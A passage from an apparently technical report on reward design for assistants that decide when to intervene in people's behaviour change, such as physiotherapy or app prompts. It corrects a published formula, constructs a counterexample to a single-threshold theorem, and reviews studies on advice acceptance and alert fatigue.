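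Multiplying G, D and c by the same number changes nothing, so only their proportions matter, and we can use these to check whether a set of values is sensible. With G = 10 and c = 3, a full recovery is worth just over three interventions. That ratio might suit a programme in which a physiotherapist phones the patient, but it is absurd for a text message. If c is tiny compared with G and D, every break-even cost exceeds it, so the assistant's threshold stops mattering and it helps wherever help works.

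### A slip in the published formula

The appendix to the 2024 paper gives a different expression for the goal-reaching policy. In the notation used here, it is

G r^(N−n) − c(1 − r^(N−n))/(1 − r).

The published expression differs from the value derived above in two ways. It subtracts c once for each level, however long the person stays there, although in the model the assistant loses c at every step where it intervenes. It also keeps subtracting c all the way to the goal, although the policy it describes stops intervening once the person acts unaided.

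The two errors pull in opposite directions. The first makes help look too cheap and the second makes it look too expensive.

| | s_1 | s_2 | s_3 | s_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even cost, corrected | 2.56 | 3.45 | 5.23 | 10.58 |
| Break-even cost, as published | 2.61 | 3.29 | 4.44 | 6.74 |

At s_1 they almost cancel, and at c = 3 both versions give the same policy. At c = 8 the two versions give different policies for the patient at s_4. Under the published expression, the assistant stops intervening, although on average she needs 1.25 more interventions before she finishes on her own.

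The first error is serious when progress is slow. If only one session in five moves her up a level, interventions at that level subtract about 4.2c, but the published expression subtracts only c. An assistant using it would start helping people it should let go. The error disappears when every session succeeds, as in the paper's basic chain simulations but not its grid simulations, where the chance that a move succeeded ranged from 0.5 to 1. The second error matters most when the person can manage a long final stretch unaided, because the expression includes a penalty for help the assistant never gives. Neither error affects Theorem 5.4, which compares the two values without relying on the appendix's expressions for them.

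### What goes into the intervention cost

A message costs almost nothing to send, so in a phone app c mainly represents the nuisance to the person. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows one way to put a number on that nuisance. It describes the algorithm for Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth well. The algorithm's reward is the number of seconds a user brushes without pressing too hard, up to 180 per session, minus a penalty for some messages.

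The penalty for sending a message depends on the user's past week. One penalty applies if the user has been brushing for more than about 111 seconds a session and has had messages on more than roughly half of the occasions. A second applies if the user has had messages on more than about 80 per cent of occasions, however well they brush. Otherwise there is no penalty. The team set a lower threshold for good brushers because it expected them to lose patience sooner.

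Experts on the team chose these cut-offs and then tuned the sizes of the penalties in simulation. Their data came from two earlier brushing studies, with 32 and 13 users. Neither study had sent any messages, so the team had to assume how repeated messages would affect people.

This penalty also has a different purpose from c. Trella and colleagues judge the algorithm by brushing alone. They subtract the penalty because the algorithm optimizes only immediate results, and would otherwise not account for the chance that today's message makes the user less responsive to tomorrow's. In the chain model, c is a real loss and messages have no later effects. A designer who sets c high to allow for annoyance is therefore using it to make up for an effect the model leaves out. This correction is crude, because a constant c is the same for the first message in a month and the tenth in a week.

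Some designers may find it easier to limit how often an assistant intervenes than to decide how much good an intervention must do to be justified. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess, an AI may override only a fixed share of the player's moves, and the method looks for those where overriding does the most good. A limit that actually restricts the assistant also implies a minimum benefit, equal to the value of the best intervention it had to forgo. So the designer still makes the judgment, though perhaps in terms that a patient could understand and argue with, such as two messages a week.

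### Who sets the goal reward and the penalty?

In the chain model, the assistant knows its own rewards from the start and has to learn only about the person. Nofshin and colleagues expect domain experts to choose the form of an intervention, such as a badge or cash, but they take G and D as given.

The rewards and losses in the simulations gave the assistant reason to help practically everyone it could influence. Quitting subtracted 50, while reaching the goal added only 1. Each step without help subtracted 0.5, which also adds up to 50 if it goes on forever at the simulations' discount factor of 0.99. Letting a person go was therefore worth −50 however quickly or slowly they quit. Intervening at every step on the way to the goal, at a loss of 1 each time, is still better than that up to 69 steps away if every step succeeds, and up to 35 if only half do. The largest simulated world was a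 grid of ten squares by seven. With these numbers, the simulations test how fast the assistant learns what a person responds to, but they provide very little evidence about its threshold for helping.

Moore and colleagues make a similar choice in words when they treat a missed intervention as a worse error than an unnecessary one, because a missed one means failure and an unnecessary one only annoys. In the running example, which error is worse depends on the numbers and on the person's state. Never helping the patient at s_4 loses the assistant 9.35, while prompting her needlessly at s_5 until she recovers loses 3.70. At s_2, though, never helping loses only 1.56, less than the needless prompts at s_5.

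In a clinical trial, the research team must set these numbers early. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial of Oralytics, which enrolled 79 people. The trial's funding rules required the team to register the whole intervention in advance, including the algorithm, and changing it midway would have made the results hard to replicate. So the team had to choose the reward before it could see how participants reacted to the prompts.

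Designers also tend to reward what they can measure. Dempsey (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, describes a trial whose algorithm sent reminders when a participant was likely to open the app within 30 minutes. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that rewards in this field are often short-term stand-ins of this kind, and that improving them may or may not improve lasting health. If the shoulder app were rewarded for daily opens, its G would measure app use, and the break-even costs would be correct for increasing app use rather than for improving health.

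You can't tell from the assistant's behaviour which goal its designer had in mind. Suppose a company sets G to 0 and D to 15 because it places no value on recovery and wants to avoid losing users. The break-even costs become 2.84, 3.67, 5.33 and 10.34, close to those for G = 10 and D = 5. At c = 3 the two assistants do the same thing at every level, because this patient can avoid quitting only by recovering. They would behave differently if the assistant could keep her from quitting without helping her recover.

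Nofshin and colleagues require that the person already hold the long-term goal, which bases G on something the patient wants. Without this condition, the assistant would use the same formulas to decide when it was worth spending effort to overcome her reluctance for the sake of someone else's target. But the condition doesn't fix the size of G, and it hardly constrains D, since she may be glad to quit. Because only proportions matter, one could find them by asking her how many prompts she would put up with to get her shoulder back.

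A patient may also change her mind. If she stops at s_4 because her shoulder is now good enough for gardening, she has arguably got what she came for. The chain model has only one state for people who stop early, so the assistant counts this as a loss of 5 and, at c = 3, would have prompted her every day to prevent it.

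## Is a single cut-off always the best rule?

The break-even formula gives a single cut-off for a patient who never slips back. Theorem 5.4 is meant to also cover patients who do slip back, as when an unused shoulder gets weaker. The theorem is false for some of these patients, because slipping back makes a holding policy possible, in which the assistant helps the patient just often enough to keep her from quitting, without her ever recovering.

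### Where the proof fails

Nofshin and colleagues assume in their proof that every episode ends in recovery or quitting, and that letting the patient go has the same value, V_quit, at every level.

However, an episode may never end. Suppose the patient can quit only from s_0 and the assistant sends a message whenever she slips to s_1. The message gets her back to s_2, she slips again, and this can go on forever. If she can also quit from higher levels, she will quit eventually, but much later than she would without the messages, and the assistant may find that delay worth sending them.

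The value of letting the patient go also depends on her level. A patient near the top has further to slide, so the penalty comes later and counts for less. The formula for V_quit omits this effect because it contains p_d but neither p_l nor p_d0. This error was harmless in the proof for the first region, but here it distorts the comparison with steering her to the goal.

### A chain on which holding is best

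The following counterexample is this report's own calculation. The chain has 21 steps and is deterministic. A session moves the patient up one step, a skipped day moves her down one, and a skipped day at s_0 makes her quit (p_g = p_l = p_d0 = 1 and p_d = 0). She never exercises without help, but with help she always exercises at s_1 and above. The assistant has γ = 0.9, c = 1 and G = D = 10.

Such a person is possible in the model. Suppose her discount factor is 0.8, recovery is worth 10, each session has a burden of 9, quitting brings a reward of 0.15, and she hardly minds losing a level. If help removes the whole burden for the day, she behaves exactly as described.

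At s_1 the assistant can do three things:

- Steer her to the goal. This takes 20 interventions and is worth 10 × 0.9^20 − (1 − 0.9^20)/0.1, or −7.57.
- Let her go. She slips to s_0 tomorrow and quits the day after, which is worth −10 × 0.9², or −8.10.
- Hold her. It helps at s_1, withholds at s_2, and repeats. It loses 1 every second day for ever, which is worth −1/(1 − 0.9²), or −5.26.

Holding is the best of these options. If she is at a higher level, the assistant can let her drop to s_1 without losing anything, then hold her there.

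| Level | Steer to the goal | Let her go | Let her slide, then hold | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 | −7.57 | −8.10 | −5.26 | help |
| s_2 | −7.30 | −7.29 | −4.74 | withhold |
| s_6 | −5.88 | −4.78 | −3.11 | withhold |
| s_12 | −2.25 | −2.54 | −1.65 | withhold |
| s_13 | −1.39 | −2.29 | −1.49 | help |
| s_20 | 8.00 | −1.09 | −0.71 | help |

Under the best policy, the assistant therefore helps at s_1, withholds help from s_2 to s_12, and helps again from s_13 until she recovers, so no single cut-off describes the policy.

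Value iteration can check this without assuming anything about the shape of the policy. It starts from a guess at the value of every level and keeps replacing each value with that of the better action, given the current values of the neighbouring levels. From s_1 to s_20 the update is

V(s_n) = max{γV(s_(n−1)), −c + γV(s_(n+1))},

where V(s_0) is −9 and the goal is worth 10. If every other value starts at 0, the value of s_1 is −1 after two rounds, −1.81 after four and −2.47 after six, and it settles at −5.26. With discounting, only one set of values satisfies all these equations at once, and it is the set in the table. The closest decisions are at s_2 and s_13, where the better action wins by about 0.10.

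A patient who starts in s_13 recovers in eight days, but if she starts one state lower, in s_12, she slides to s_1 and then moves between s_1 and s_2 forever, with a message every second day. The assistant acts this way even though it gives as much weight to her recovering as to her not quitting.

Even without the missing third plan, if the assistant could only steer her to the goal or let her go, it should steer at s_1, let go from s_2 to s_11, and steer again from s_12. The assistant's threshold, as Nofshin and colleagues define it, therefore doesn't exist. Their formula misses this because, with p_d = 0, it sets the value of letting go to 0 everywhere. It would place the threshold at s_14, where the assistant would do nothing while she slid for two weeks and then quit. Doing nothing there is worth −2.06, while helping her from there is worth −0.43.

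### Why it pays to postpone a loss

An assistant that discounts the future prefers a later loss to an earlier one. In the example, letting her go from s_1 has a present value of −Dγ². One intervention postpones that loss by two days, which saves

Dγ²(1 − γ²) = 8.1 × 0.19 = 1.54.

The intervention subtracts only 1. Two days later, the assistant faces the same choice, with the same result. The assistant is like a borrower who keeps paying interest because it is less than the benefit of delaying repayment.

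The example works for a range of numbers. At s_1, holding is best for any intervention cost c between about 0.35 and 1.54. At lower costs it is better to steer her to the goal, and at higher costs it is better to let her go. With c back at 1, holding is better than steering on any chain of 15 steps or more.

A single cut-off can also fail when the patient may quit above s_0. Suppose she quits on 5 per cent of skipped days and slips back on the rest (p_d = 0.05, p_l = 0.95). At s_1, steering is still worth −7.57 and letting go −8.15, while alternating between help and silence is worth −6.10. The best policy now helps at s_1, withholds from s_2 to s_9 and helps from s_10 onwards. A patient who starts at s_1 is certain to quit eventually, but after 40 days on average instead of two. The assistant therefore accepts some loss for a patient it expects to quit, which the proof rules out. Alternating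 remains better than steering until the chance of quitting on each skipped day above s_0 reaches about 0.22.

An assistant that gives more weight to the future gains less from delay. At γ = 0.99 in the original example, delaying by two days gains about 0.2 but still loses 1. Holding is then worth −50.25 at s_1, compared with −10.03 for steering and −9.80 for letting go. The best policy withholds at s_0 and s_1 and helps from s_2 onward, so it again has a single cut-off.

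But γ = 0.99 is no guarantee, because the result depends on how much delay a single intervention produces, which in turn depends on how quickly progress fades. If the patient loses a level on only one skipped day in twenty, one intervention produces a delay of about three weeks. Holding is then worth −5.67 at s_1, while letting her go is worth −8.24 and steering is still worth −10.03. This version is arguably closer to physiotherapy than the original one, because strength fades over weeks rather than overnight.

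Discounting also shows why the two endings in the proof aren't enough, because it acts like a third. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes how to recast a discounted problem as one in which every policy ends. A discount factor of 0.9 works like a one-in-ten chance each day that everything stops, with no further gain or loss. An assistant that holds the patient is in effect betting that this will happen before she quits. A programme that closes on a fixed date can create the same incentive without any discounting. If the assistant incurs the penalty only when she leaves before that date, keeping her enrolled until then may serve its objective better than getting her well.

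### Conditions that restore the cut-off

The counterexample works only if a skipped day carries a higher chance of quitting at the bottom level than at the levels above it. If that chance is the same at every level (p_d0 = p_d), a single cut-off is always best, however fast she slips.

Slipping back no longer affects when she quits, so letting her go has the same value, V_quit, at every level. Each day on which help gets her to exercise delays that loss by one day, a gain of (1 − γ)|V_quit|. Suppose c is higher than this gain. A plan that helps at one level and withholds help at the next can never get her past the level where it withholds help, so its interventions only delay the loss, and each subtracts more than the delay is worth. Letting her go is better. So wherever helping is best, it must also be best at every later level where she needs it. If c is lower than the gain, every day of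 help is worth more than it subtracts, and recovery is worth more to the assistant than endless delay, so it should help wherever help works. This extends the earlier result, which also required that she never slip back.

Removing discounting also works, as long as a patient left alone is sure to quit eventually. Delaying a loss of D then no longer makes it smaller, and a policy that holds her forever keeps subtracting c without end. The general result goes back to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991). *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) states it for problems where the aim is to reach an end state at the lowest expected total cost. If at least one policy is certain to reach the end state from every state, and every policy without that certainty has an infinite expected cost from some state, then the best policy is certain to reach the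 end state. The chain fits this form if recovery and quitting are treated as one end state with different final costs.

The second condition holds automatically when every step has a positive cost. In the chain model idle days have zero cost, so the condition has to be checked. A patient who neither slips nor quits when she skips (p_l = p_d = p_d0 = 0) stays where she is for ever, at no cost to the assistant. Cohen and colleagues handle zero-cost steps by adding a small cost to each and letting it shrink towards zero, which selects the best policy among those that end.

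With discounting, a tiny penalty isn't enough, because it has to cancel the benefit of delay, which is (1 − γ)D for each day that a loss of D is put off. If the assistant's penalty for an idle day is at least that large, and its penalty for an intervention is no smaller than for an idle day, holding can't do better than letting her go.

The simulations in the 2024 paper meet this condition exactly. Delaying the penalty by one day saves 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, the same as the charge for an idle step. Alternating help and silence for ever would be worth about −75, while letting the person go is worth −50. The experiments therefore could not have exposed the gap in the proof, even though the simulated people could slip back. In the counterexample, the full charge would be 1, but 0.5 is enough to make the assistant help at every level from s_1 up, because the value of holding at s_1 falls to −7.63,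 just below the −7.57 for steering.

The follow-up study on hyperbolic discounting has no idle charge. Moore and colleagues still model a person as heading for either the goal or a "distractor", but they don't return to Theorem 5.4. Their assistant loses 1 when the person reaches the distractor and either 0.1 or 0.2 for each intervention, since the paper gives different figures in different places. At their discount factor of 0.99, an intervention that only delays the loss would have to delay it by at least 11 days before it could be worthwhile, or 23 days if each intervention loses 0.2.

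An idle charge represents something real if keeping a patient enrolled uses staff time, or if each day with a bad shoulder is itself a harm. If a designer adds one only to get a tidy policy, it will also change when the assistant gives up on people, because a patient who lingers now counts against the assistant more than one who leaves quickly. A designer who objects to holding itself could instead restrict the assistant to plans that either aim at recovery or spend nothing. The assistant would have to commit to one of these plans, because if it can revise its plan every day, it can end up holding again.

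### What happens to the equivalence results

Nofshin and colleagues claim that an assistant that plans by modeling a person as a chain will still choose the right interventions for many people who are more complicated than that. They call two models of a person equivalent if, after matching the states and actions of one to those of the other, the assistant's best policy is the same in both, even if the two people behave differently in other respects.

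According to Theorem 5.4, every chain leads to a three-window policy. Conversely, by Theorem 5.5, if the best policy for some person has three windows, then some chain has that same best policy. Together, the theorems would mean that chains can produce exactly the three-window policies. The counterexample disproves Theorem 5.4, so chains can produce other policies too. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the three-window format, but it also means the chain model can represent more kinds of people than the paper claims.

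The proof of Theorem 5.5 also treats the assistant's threshold as settled, though it depends on the chances of slipping and quitting. Nofshin and colleagues set all those chances to 0 and p_g to 1 to construct a chain with any human thresholds they like. Nobody ever quits in that chain, so the assistant has no penalty to avoid and withholding is worth 0. The assistant should help the patient from the last section in s_2, because helping is worth −2.69 and withholding −4.25. In the constructed chain with the same rewards, helping from s_2 is worth −0.41, so the assistant would withhold there. Her own chain does give the right policy, so the theorem isn't false in her case, but the construction doesn't prove it.

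#### Monotonic chains

In a monotonic chain, the chances can vary from level to level, as long as continuing becomes more attractive relative to giving up as the person nears the goal. In the paper's example, the chance of quitting falls as the person approaches recovery. Nofshin and colleagues point out that such a person still has a human threshold and conclude that the proof of Theorem 5.4 applies unchanged. The proof has the same gap here, and the gap can arise even if the person never slips back.

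A single cut-off fails for the patient from the last section if we raise D to 10 and set her chance of quitting on a skipped day to 0.3 at s_0 and s_1 but only 0.01 from s_2 upwards. Her human thresholds don't change. At s_2, letting her go is now worth −1.60, because she will probably stay for months, while steering her to the goal is worth −2.69. At s_1, letting her go is worth −8.51, while the best plan, helping her up to s_2 and then stopping, is worth −5.20. At s_3, steering is worth 1.08. The assistant should therefore help at s_1, withhold at s_2 and help again at s_3 and s_4. It is plausible that real patients become less likely to quit as they near the goal, so this failure is harder to dismiss than one that needs a 21-step slide.

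#### Progress worlds

A progress world has several dimensions, such as joint strength and the ability to do daily tasks, but every state can be placed on one line between quitting and the goal. States equally far from the goal must also be equally far from quitting. Nofshin and colleagues match each state to a level on a chain and show that the chances and rewards agree between the progress world and the chain. If they do, the assistant faces the same problem in both and has the same best policy, so the reduction holds whether or not that policy is a single cut-off.

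The three windows may not hold in a progress world, where a person who skips moves back one step at a time and can quit only from the last state before the exit. The matching chain therefore has p_d = 0 and p_g = p_l = p_d0 = p. Setting p = 1 with 21 steps gives the counterexample. With p = 0.8 and the same rewards for the assistant, holding at s_1 is worth −5.32, compared with −7.71 for letting go and −8.52 for steering.

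#### Multi-chain worlds

Multi-chain worlds add separate routes to quitting, such as pain or falling motivation. In the simpler case, any one of them can lead the person to quit abruptly on a day she skips. With three routes, each with a 10 per cent chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The combined chance is the same at every level, so p_d0 equals p_d, and both the equivalence and the single cut-off hold even if she slips back.

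The second case adds fatigue. Each session brings the patient closer to recovery but also tires her. A rest day lets her recover from fatigue, and she quits if her fatigue reaches its limit. Nofshin and colleagues match this world to a chain with p_g = p_l = p_d0 = 1 and p_d = 0. These are the same probabilities as in the counterexample, so even an exact match wouldn't imply a three-window policy.

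The match between the patient and the chain isn't exact, because its formula counts the days she needs to reach the goal, including rest days, but not how close she is to quitting. Suppose recovery takes 11 steps and she quits when her fatigue reaches 11. A patient with 5 steps of progress and fatigue of 10 corresponds to level 11 of the chain. If she takes the action that stands for skipping, her fatigue reaches the limit and she quits, whereas the person on the chain only slips to level 10. An assistant using that chain would plan as if it had 11 more days to act.

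## What if the help itself drives the person away?

In the chain model, messages have no after-effects and can't make the patient leave. The Oralytics team could only approximate these effects with a penalty for frequent prompts. That penalty can be calculated from a model in which help changes how the person responds later. Such a model also adds a second reason to withhold help, which is to keep the person from leaving.

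### Advice that teaches people to ignore advice

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model a person who makes a series of decisions, each right or wrong, while an AI either advises or stays silent. In one of their examples, a car warns of collisions as its driver pulls into the garage at home. The driver has parked there countless times and learns to ignore the warnings, including any later one that matters.

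Each decision comes in a familiar or an unfamiliar context, and at each step the context switches with probability φ, normally 0.1. A person deciding alone is right with probability α_H (normally 1) in a familiar context and α_L (normally 0.3) in an unfamiliar one. The advice is always correct, and the person follows it with probability θ, the engagement level. If they ignore it, they do as well as they would alone. With θ at 0.5, an advised person in an unfamiliar context is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

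The engagement level then moves up or down, at a speed set by the update rate η. Steyvers and Mayer use five rules:

| The assistant | What happens | Next engagement level |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The person is right and would have been right alone | θ(1 − η) |
| Advises | The person follows the advice and avoids a mistake | θ + η(1 − θ) |
| Advises | The person ignores the advice and makes a mistake | θ + η(1 − θ) |
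| Stays silent | The person is right | θ |
| Stays silent | The person makes a mistake | θ + η(1 − θ) |

If someone starts fully engaged, with η at 0.3, and gets two pieces of advice she didn't need, her engagement falls from 1 to 0.7 and then to 0.49. If the next decision is unfamiliar, advice gives her a 64 per cent chance of being right. She would have been certain to follow that advice if the assistant had stayed silent both times. Her engagement returns to 0.75 only after two decisions that she would have got wrong alone.

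Under these rules, advice never raises engagement more than silence would. Engagement rises whenever the person would have gone wrong alone, whether or not the assistant speaks, so someone who has just made a mistake alone becomes exactly as receptive as someone whom advice has just saved from one. When the person would have been right, advice lowers engagement, while silence leaves it unchanged. The assumption that mistakes make people more receptive may fit a driver who switched the warnings off and then scraped the car. It fits the shoulder patient less well, since she might blame the app for not helping.

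If the assistant always gives advice, the person's average engagement level drifts towards 1 − α, where α is their chance of being right without help. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time on their own ends up following about 30 per cent of the advice.

### Planning for a person whose attention is hidden

The assistant sees the context and whether each decision was right, but it can't see θ or tell whether the person followed the advice or reached the same answer alone. Steyvers and Mayer therefore treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. The assistant keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible value of the hidden part, and revises it after every observation.

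Suppose the assistant thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. It advises in an unfamiliar context, and the person makes a mistake. Since the advice is always correct, she must have ignored it. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 if θ was 0.9, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if θ was 0.3. The assistant should now assign a probability of 0.49/0.56, or 87.5 per cent, to θ having been 0.3. It also has to apply the update rule, because if θ was 0.3, the mistake has raised it to 0.51.

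In the simulations, θ can take 20 values, and the assistant chooses its actions by forward search. It starts from its current belief and considers both actions, along with every combination of context and outcome it might observe after each. It updates the belief for each case and repeats the process, adding up rewards and discounting later ones. Two actions and four possible observations make eight branches per step, so a search three steps deep has 512. The assistant stops at a set depth and takes the action with the highest total. Its only reward is 1 for each correct decision, and there is no direct penalty for giving advice.

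The equations of the model lead to a much simpler rule than this procedure suggests. In a context where the person would be right with probability α, advising now raises the chance of a correct decision by θ(1 − α). With probability α the advice is redundant and lowers engagement by ηθ. Let W be the value, from the next step onwards, of one extra unit of engagement. The assistant should advise when

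θ(1 − α) > γαηθW.

The engagement level appears on both sides and cancels. W doesn't depend on it either, because every update is linear in θ on average. An assistant that knows the current context can therefore choose correctly without knowing how engaged the person is, as long as it knows how likely she is to manage alone.

At the standard settings and a discount factor of 0.95, advice in an unfamiliar context gains 0.7θ now and loses about 0.16θ later, so the assistant should give it. Advice in a familiar context gains nothing, because the person always decides correctly there. If she sometimes makes mistakes in familiar contexts too, constant advice becomes the best policy once α_H falls below about 0.79.

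The cancellation depends on the particular update rules. If engagement could fall so low that the person never returned, the assistant would have to be more careful with people near that level, and it would need to know who they were.

### How much does holding back gain?

Steyvers and Mayer illustrate the model with a single run of 100 decisions in which the context alternates every 20 steps. The person gets 91 per cent of decisions right with the planning assistant, 85 per cent with constant advice and 77 per cent with no advice. The planning assistant stays silent in familiar contexts, so the person is still listening when the context changes.

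They then vary one setting at a time, with contexts that switch at random. The lead over constant advice is smaller here, at three percentage points for the standard settings.

| Setting | Planner | Always advise | Never advise | Share of steps on which the planner advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6 | 83.6 | 65.1 | 0.50 |
| α_L = 0 | 92.8 | 87.5 | 50.5 | 0.50 |
| α_L = 0.5 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 0.50 |
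| α_L = 0.7 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 0.50 |
| α_H = 0.7 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 50.1 | 1.00 |
| α_H = 0.8 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.1 | 1.00 |
| α_H = 0.9 | 82.5 | 80.6 | 60.1 | 0.50 |
| η = 0.1 | 87.0 | 80.9 | 65.1 | 0.50 |
| η = 0.5 | 86.4 | 84.9 | 65.1 | 0.50 |
| φ = 0.05 | 87.6 | 85.5 | 64.1 | 0.51 |
| φ = 0.3 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 0.50 |
| φ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 65.3 | 0.49 |

Always advising is as good as planning when α_H is 0.7 or 0.8, close to the switch point calculated from the equations. It is nearly as good when the person does well even in unfamiliar contexts, or when the context changes randomly between steps. Planning has the largest advantage when the update rate is slow, because an assistant that has lost someone's attention then takes longer to regain it.

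Steyvers and Mayer didn't test the obvious simple rule of advising in every unfamiliar context and never in a familiar one. At the standard settings, engagement under that rule settles at 0.7, so the person is right in 79 per cent of unfamiliar decisions and in all familiar ones. Overall accuracy is then 89.5 per cent, whatever φ is, compared with 86.6 per cent for the planner. The same arithmetic gives 83.9 per cent for constant advice and 65 per cent for none, close to the simulated figures, so chance probably doesn't explain the planner's lower accuracy. The planner's search may have covered too few steps, or the simulated assistant may have had to act before observing the current context. The second explanation would fit the fall in the planner's accuracy as φ rises.

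The model assumes that the person can tell how they would have done without the advice. That is reasonable if they decide before the advice appears, but a driver who brakes at a warning may never know whether they would have braked anyway. The advice is also free of errors, so the model leaves out a common reason for ignoring an assistant. Nobody in the model ever leaves permanently, though Steyvers and Mayer mention this as an extension. They also have no behavioural data to test any of the five rules.

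### When the person can leave for good

*StepCountJITAI* (Karine and Marlin, 2024) simulates an app that sends people messages encouraging them to walk more. The simulated participants can drop out. Each day's message can be generic or tailored to one of two contexts, such as being stressed or relaxed. The app has to infer the participant's context, so it sometimes sends the wrong kind of message.

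The simulator tracks two after-effects of messages. The first is habituation, or getting used to messages, which reduces the number of steps each message adds. It rises with every message and falls on days without one. The second is the risk of disengagement, which rises when a message doesn't match the context. A matched or generic message lowers the risk by a tenth, and sending no message leaves it unchanged. Once the risk passes a threshold, the participant abandons the study and all later rewards are 0.

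Habituation alone is a strong reason for silence. In the settings of a later version of the simulator, each message raises habituation by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, and each silent day removes a tenth of it. A well-matched message adds 200 steps for someone who isn't habituated. If the assistant sends a well-matched message every day, the messages have no effect after 20 days. If it sends one every second day, habituation levels off at about a half and each message adds about 100 steps, or 50 a day. One message every third day adds almost as many, 49 a day.

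The risk of dropout, by contrast, doesn't fall when the assistant sends nothing. With the default settings, a mismatched message adds 0.4 to the risk, and it takes seven good messages to halve that. An assistant that is unsure of the context therefore has a reason to send a generic message, even though a tailored one would add more steps that day on average. Karine and Marlin found that Thompson sampling, a learning method that here used only immediate results, produced about half as many steps as methods that plan ahead. But the planning methods trained on 1,500 simulated trials, far more than anyone could run with real people.

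The later version adds days when the participant can't walk, perhaps because of flu or a sprained ankle. In *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, Karine and Marlin (2025) let participants describe how they feel in their own words, and a language model reads the description and blocks unsuitable messages. Under the harshest settings, each message sent to someone who can't walk adds at least 0.4 to the risk of dropout, and the participant leaves when it reaches 1, so three such messages are enough. In one of these settings, where participants often became unable to walk, every run without the filter ended in dropout before the 50 days were up, though Karine and Marlin repeated each experiment only five times.

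Karine and Marlin unexpectedly found that, with the filter on, simulated participants walked more in total when they were more often unable to walk. They explain that the underlying learner sends too many messages because it doesn't account for effects on later days, and that habituation fell on the days when messages were blocked. They suspect this is also why the language model that best judged the descriptions didn't produce the most steps. A smaller model wrongly blocked more messages, and sending fewer seems to have helped.

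The two models differ on what an assistant should do after a mistake. In the walking simulator, an assistant that has just annoyed someone can repair the damage only by sending a better message. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, speaking again is never better for engagement than staying silent, and the assistant should wait for a decision the person is likely to get wrong. Both models rest on assumptions about people that their designers built in, so neither can settle which approach is right.

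### Do people listen more to an assistant that holds back?

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, in which 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. For each one, they chose an option, saw a message from the AI and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, picked at random, and was told that the AI advised only when it judged its input beneficial. All the advice was sound, and nobody learned whether their choices were right.

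The team then counted how often people accepted the advice on the last two decisions, where both groups received it. Among the quarter who rated their own financial skills highest, the acceptance rate was 38 per cent with constant advice and 53 per cent with the AI that sometimes held back. Among everyone else, the rates were 73 and 68 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The effects on these two kinds of user differed by more than chance would explain. The effect did not vary in this way with people's actual accuracy, so it depended on how expert they thought they were.

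Holding back advice seems to have kept the experts willing to listen, rather than making them more willing. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases where a self-rated expert had first chosen a poor option. Before the AI withheld anything, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates, 61 and 57 per cent. Afterwards the rate was 67 per cent with the quieter AI and 41 per cent with constant advice. The fall with constant advice is the kind of decline Steyvers and Mayer assume. It appeared within 15 minutes, but was only marginally significant by itself.

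The cause is less clear. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that weighing up each recommendation is tiring, and self-rated experts did report less mental burden with the quieter AI, 2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale. But they estimate that this relief accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. The comparison group also had an unusual source of irritation, because on two decisions the AI recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen well. Further checks found no sign that such disagreements caused the decline.

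An earlier experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) distinguishes whether people follow advice from whether it helps them. Each of 1,096 participants estimated, for each of 50 criminal defendants, the risk that the defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In a group that got advice at random times, people who happened to receive it less often followed it more (correlations of −0.23 and −0.29 on two measures), which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. That group accepted 68 per cent of the advice, compared with 31 per cent in a group that always received it.

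Yet the random group's estimates were no better than the constant-advice group's. People did better only with a system that had learned to advise them when its estimate was likely to be better than theirs. They scored an average of 0.62 out of 1, against 0.58 for both of the other groups. So withholding advice can make people more attentive, but the assistant still has to give it when they need it.

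Neither experiment let people switch the assistant off, and nor did a study with a physical robot. Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, had 32 volunteers play a nurse who collects food, fluids and medicine for a patient. Each did the task twice, once with each of two robots. The insistent robot followed them around, offered help whenever they turned or moved, and asked them to look at it when they spoke. The quieter robot kept its distance unless they asked for help or the situation suggested they needed it.

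Volunteers rated the insistent robot clearly more intrusive than the quieter one, at 2.88 versus 1.91 on a five-point scale, but their engagement scores were nearly identical, at 3.64 and 3.57. Fourteen people preferred the insistent robot, 15 the quieter one, and three had no preference. Some of those who liked the insistent robot found it intrusive but also good company in an unfamiliar place. Some people felt less supported and more isolated with the quieter one.

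This result only slightly weakens the idea that intrusive help must drive people away. The engagement score came from a questionnaire about the experience and didn't measure whether people would later follow the robot's advice. Each session took five or six minutes, and everyone had to speak to the robot at least once to finish. The two robots also differed more in how closely they followed people than in how much they talked, averaging 28 and 26 utterances per session.

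### Alert fatigue outside the laboratory

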